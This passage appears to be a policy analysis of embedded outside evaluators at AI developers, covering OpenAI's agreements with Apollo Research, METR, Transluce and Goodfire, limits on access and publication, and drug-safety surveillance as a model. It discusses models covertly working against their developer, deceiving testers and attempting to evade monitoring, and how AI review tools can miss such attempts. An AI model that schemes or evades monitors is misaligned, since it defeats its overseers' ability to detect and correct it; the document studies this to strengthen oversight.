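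The signatories also want evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and customers' privacy. Evaluators should be safe from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Their access should match that of senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

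Some signatories work for organisations that carry out embedded assessments, including METR and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. They would benefit from generous terms, but they also know from experience which restrictions hinder assessments.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also expressed general support. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. At the time, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* described OpenAI as apparently the first company to host embedded evaluators, though Anthropic had hosted METR's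 short pilot in March.

| Organisation | What it will examine | What it can see | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether the company would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably the monitors | Checkpoints, samples from training and tests, monitoring records | Its findings, after redaction |
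| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | A report, limited to released models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December and plans to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has chosen. The scope of METR's monitor assessment was still under discussion in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than outside review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat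 Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work.

OpenAI controls much of what Apollo's evaluators see. The two companies have agreed on particular models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo's staff may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

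Under another rule, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could look for evidence in the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a casual remark that turns out to be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI time to prepare a response to anything awkward.

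Transluce takes no payment for the pilot described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the evaluators. These evaluators can ask for more access during the six weeks, and Transluce will publish what they requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". This exception is far broader than the critical interests in the open letter, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

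The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main reason to put evaluators inside a company is to examine such models before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could not tell the public.

It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report and can hear complaints about access or redactions. The committee has some influence over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's governance, quotes the committee's Zico Kolter as saying that the committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed and met no resistance. But the campaign notes that the dates and reasons are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how bad a finding would have to be for the committee to request a delay.

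### The promise of employee-like access

Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find what they have overlooked.

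Tomek Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He knows how the company works with outside evaluators because he had been its technical contact for two of them, but he is not a neutral observer, since OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's agreement is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

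OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the September accord with the White House.

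The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's September promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. A six-week pilot can reasonably begin with less access, because a company has no experience of letting outsiders into its systems and rivals would pay well for what those outsiders learn. But Altman did not reserve full access for a later phase, and OpenAI has not said when it will grant it.

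The rules on what reviewers can publish have improved more than their access. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. After the summer assessment of the monitors, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce can now at least tell readers when a redaction weakens the public evidence for a conclusion, although readers still can't check the redacted material.

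*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use. It should have a deadline, as the open letter recommends for redactions, and evaluators should test the repair before they call the problem fixed.

### Surveillance of medicines after approval

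Embedded evaluators see what happens inside the developer but not most of what happens to its customers. In medicine, regulators have long collected evidence from ordinary use. Drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them, and doctors and patients can send reports directly. A useful report describes the patient, the product, the dates of treatment and what went wrong. The agency looks for patterns too rare to show up in a trial.

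One such pattern ended the use of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with one of about 4,600 infants who received a placebo. That difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of the condition, and health officials advised doctors to suspend use of the vaccine. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. The extra risk was roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

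The reports gave officials a reason to pause and investigate, but did not prove that the vaccine caused the blockage, since some infants develop it without being vaccinated.

The main weakness of these systems is that most side effects go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. Reporting rates also vary, so reports may rise only because a newspaper has written about the drug. The FDA partly compensates by searching insurance and medical records for problems that nobody reported.

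AI developers could do better here than drug companies, which cannot watch every patient, because many developers hold records of what their models did. Subject to their customers' privacy, they can search conversations for signs of dangerous help or flattery. They cannot search conversations that people have with a downloaded model on their own computers, and users may suffer harm later that doesn't appear in any conversation. Complaints and searches would therefore both be useful, with outsiders able to see the complaints and check the searches.

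A report about an AI model would also have to identify the model's configuration, which might change several times in 11 months, the time it took to discover the problem with RotaShield. Each answer could include a code that the developer can match to the exact configuration, much as a vaccine carries a batch number.

### AI tools for reviewers

A continuous review produces far more material than people can read. Three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer had six days on site and so much to examine that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they warned in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details.

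This need not contradict King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews of scientific papers beat those of well-paid experts, because the tasks differ. A referee assesses one finished text, whereas the investigators had to reconstruct what many agents had done and why, using records not written for a reader. Even in ordinary papers, the models Hamroun tested missed many of the planted flaws.

In an invented example, evaluators have 100,000 records of agents at work, 20 of which contain a real attempt to evade monitoring. An AI tool that catches 60 per cent of these attempts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless records would flag 12 real attempts and about 1,000 harmless records. People could read these records in a few weeks and would discover a serious problem. They would probably have missed it by reading a random sample of the same size, which would contain 0.2 attempts on average.

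The same tool would be a poor basis for saying that no attempt had ever taken place, because if there had been only one, the tool would have had a 40 per cent chance of missing it. AI tools are therefore much better at finding evidence against a developer's claim than at confirming that a model has made no such attempts.

Evaluators can measure how much their tools miss the way the *BMJ* tested its referees, by planting known attempts among the records without telling whoever runs the tool, then counting how many it finds. The planted cases would have to resemble what a capable model might do, and nobody can be sure that they do. An AI reviewer is also software, so evaluators should repeat the test whenever it changes. They should also avoid relying only on a model from the company under review, because that model might share the blind spots of the models it examines.

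### Scarce experts and close relationships

Continuous assessment needs many more specialists than a short review. Apollo is sending six people to one developer to study one kind of risk. Keeping a team of that size at five developers all year would take 30 people, and they would not cover biological weapons, cybersecurity or the safeguards customers rely on. The companies could easily afford the salaries, but finding the people is harder. The Frontier Model Forum describes the supply of outside assessors as "relatively nascent".

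Developers also worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, according to The Straits Times. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting evaluators, keeping their computers on site and barring them from working for a competitor for some time afterwards. Charnock and colleagues suggest such cooling-off periods. A waiting period should also apply to jobs at the company under review, so that evaluators aren't tempted to impress a future employer. But each restriction makes the work less attractive to people who could earn more at a developer, so evaluators may need compensation for the months when they can't take those jobs.

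Evaluators who stay long may become too sympathetic to the company they are evaluating. They share an office with its staff, depend on them for explanations and may come to accept the company's view of which risks are realistic. They may also judge their own work. An evaluator that suggests a better monitor in March and assesses it in June has a reason to find that it works. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, which gives it useful knowledge but also a stake in the results. Its policy of excluding staff with a financial interest in the company under review does not cover these non-financial ties.

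A partial remedy comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each may stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate too, though each replacement would need weeks to learn the company's systems. A cheaper safeguard would be to have a second organisation repeat a sample of the first evaluator's tests each year without seeing its conclusions beforehand.

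The developer's power to end the arrangement is harder to deal with. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its report, even if it takes no money from the developer. Guaranteed funding from elsewhere would help it survive the loss of a contract, but would not restore its access. Protecting access would take a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short, or a law that obliges the developer to let some evaluator in.

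Not every developer or risk needs a permanent team. A small company with a model well below the frontier could rely on ordinary testing and user reports. Continuous review makes most sense when a company gives powerful agents access to its own research and computers, because a fault can cause harm before the company sets a release date. For a product whose main risks come from its customers, the same experts might achieve more by retesting it after each material change.
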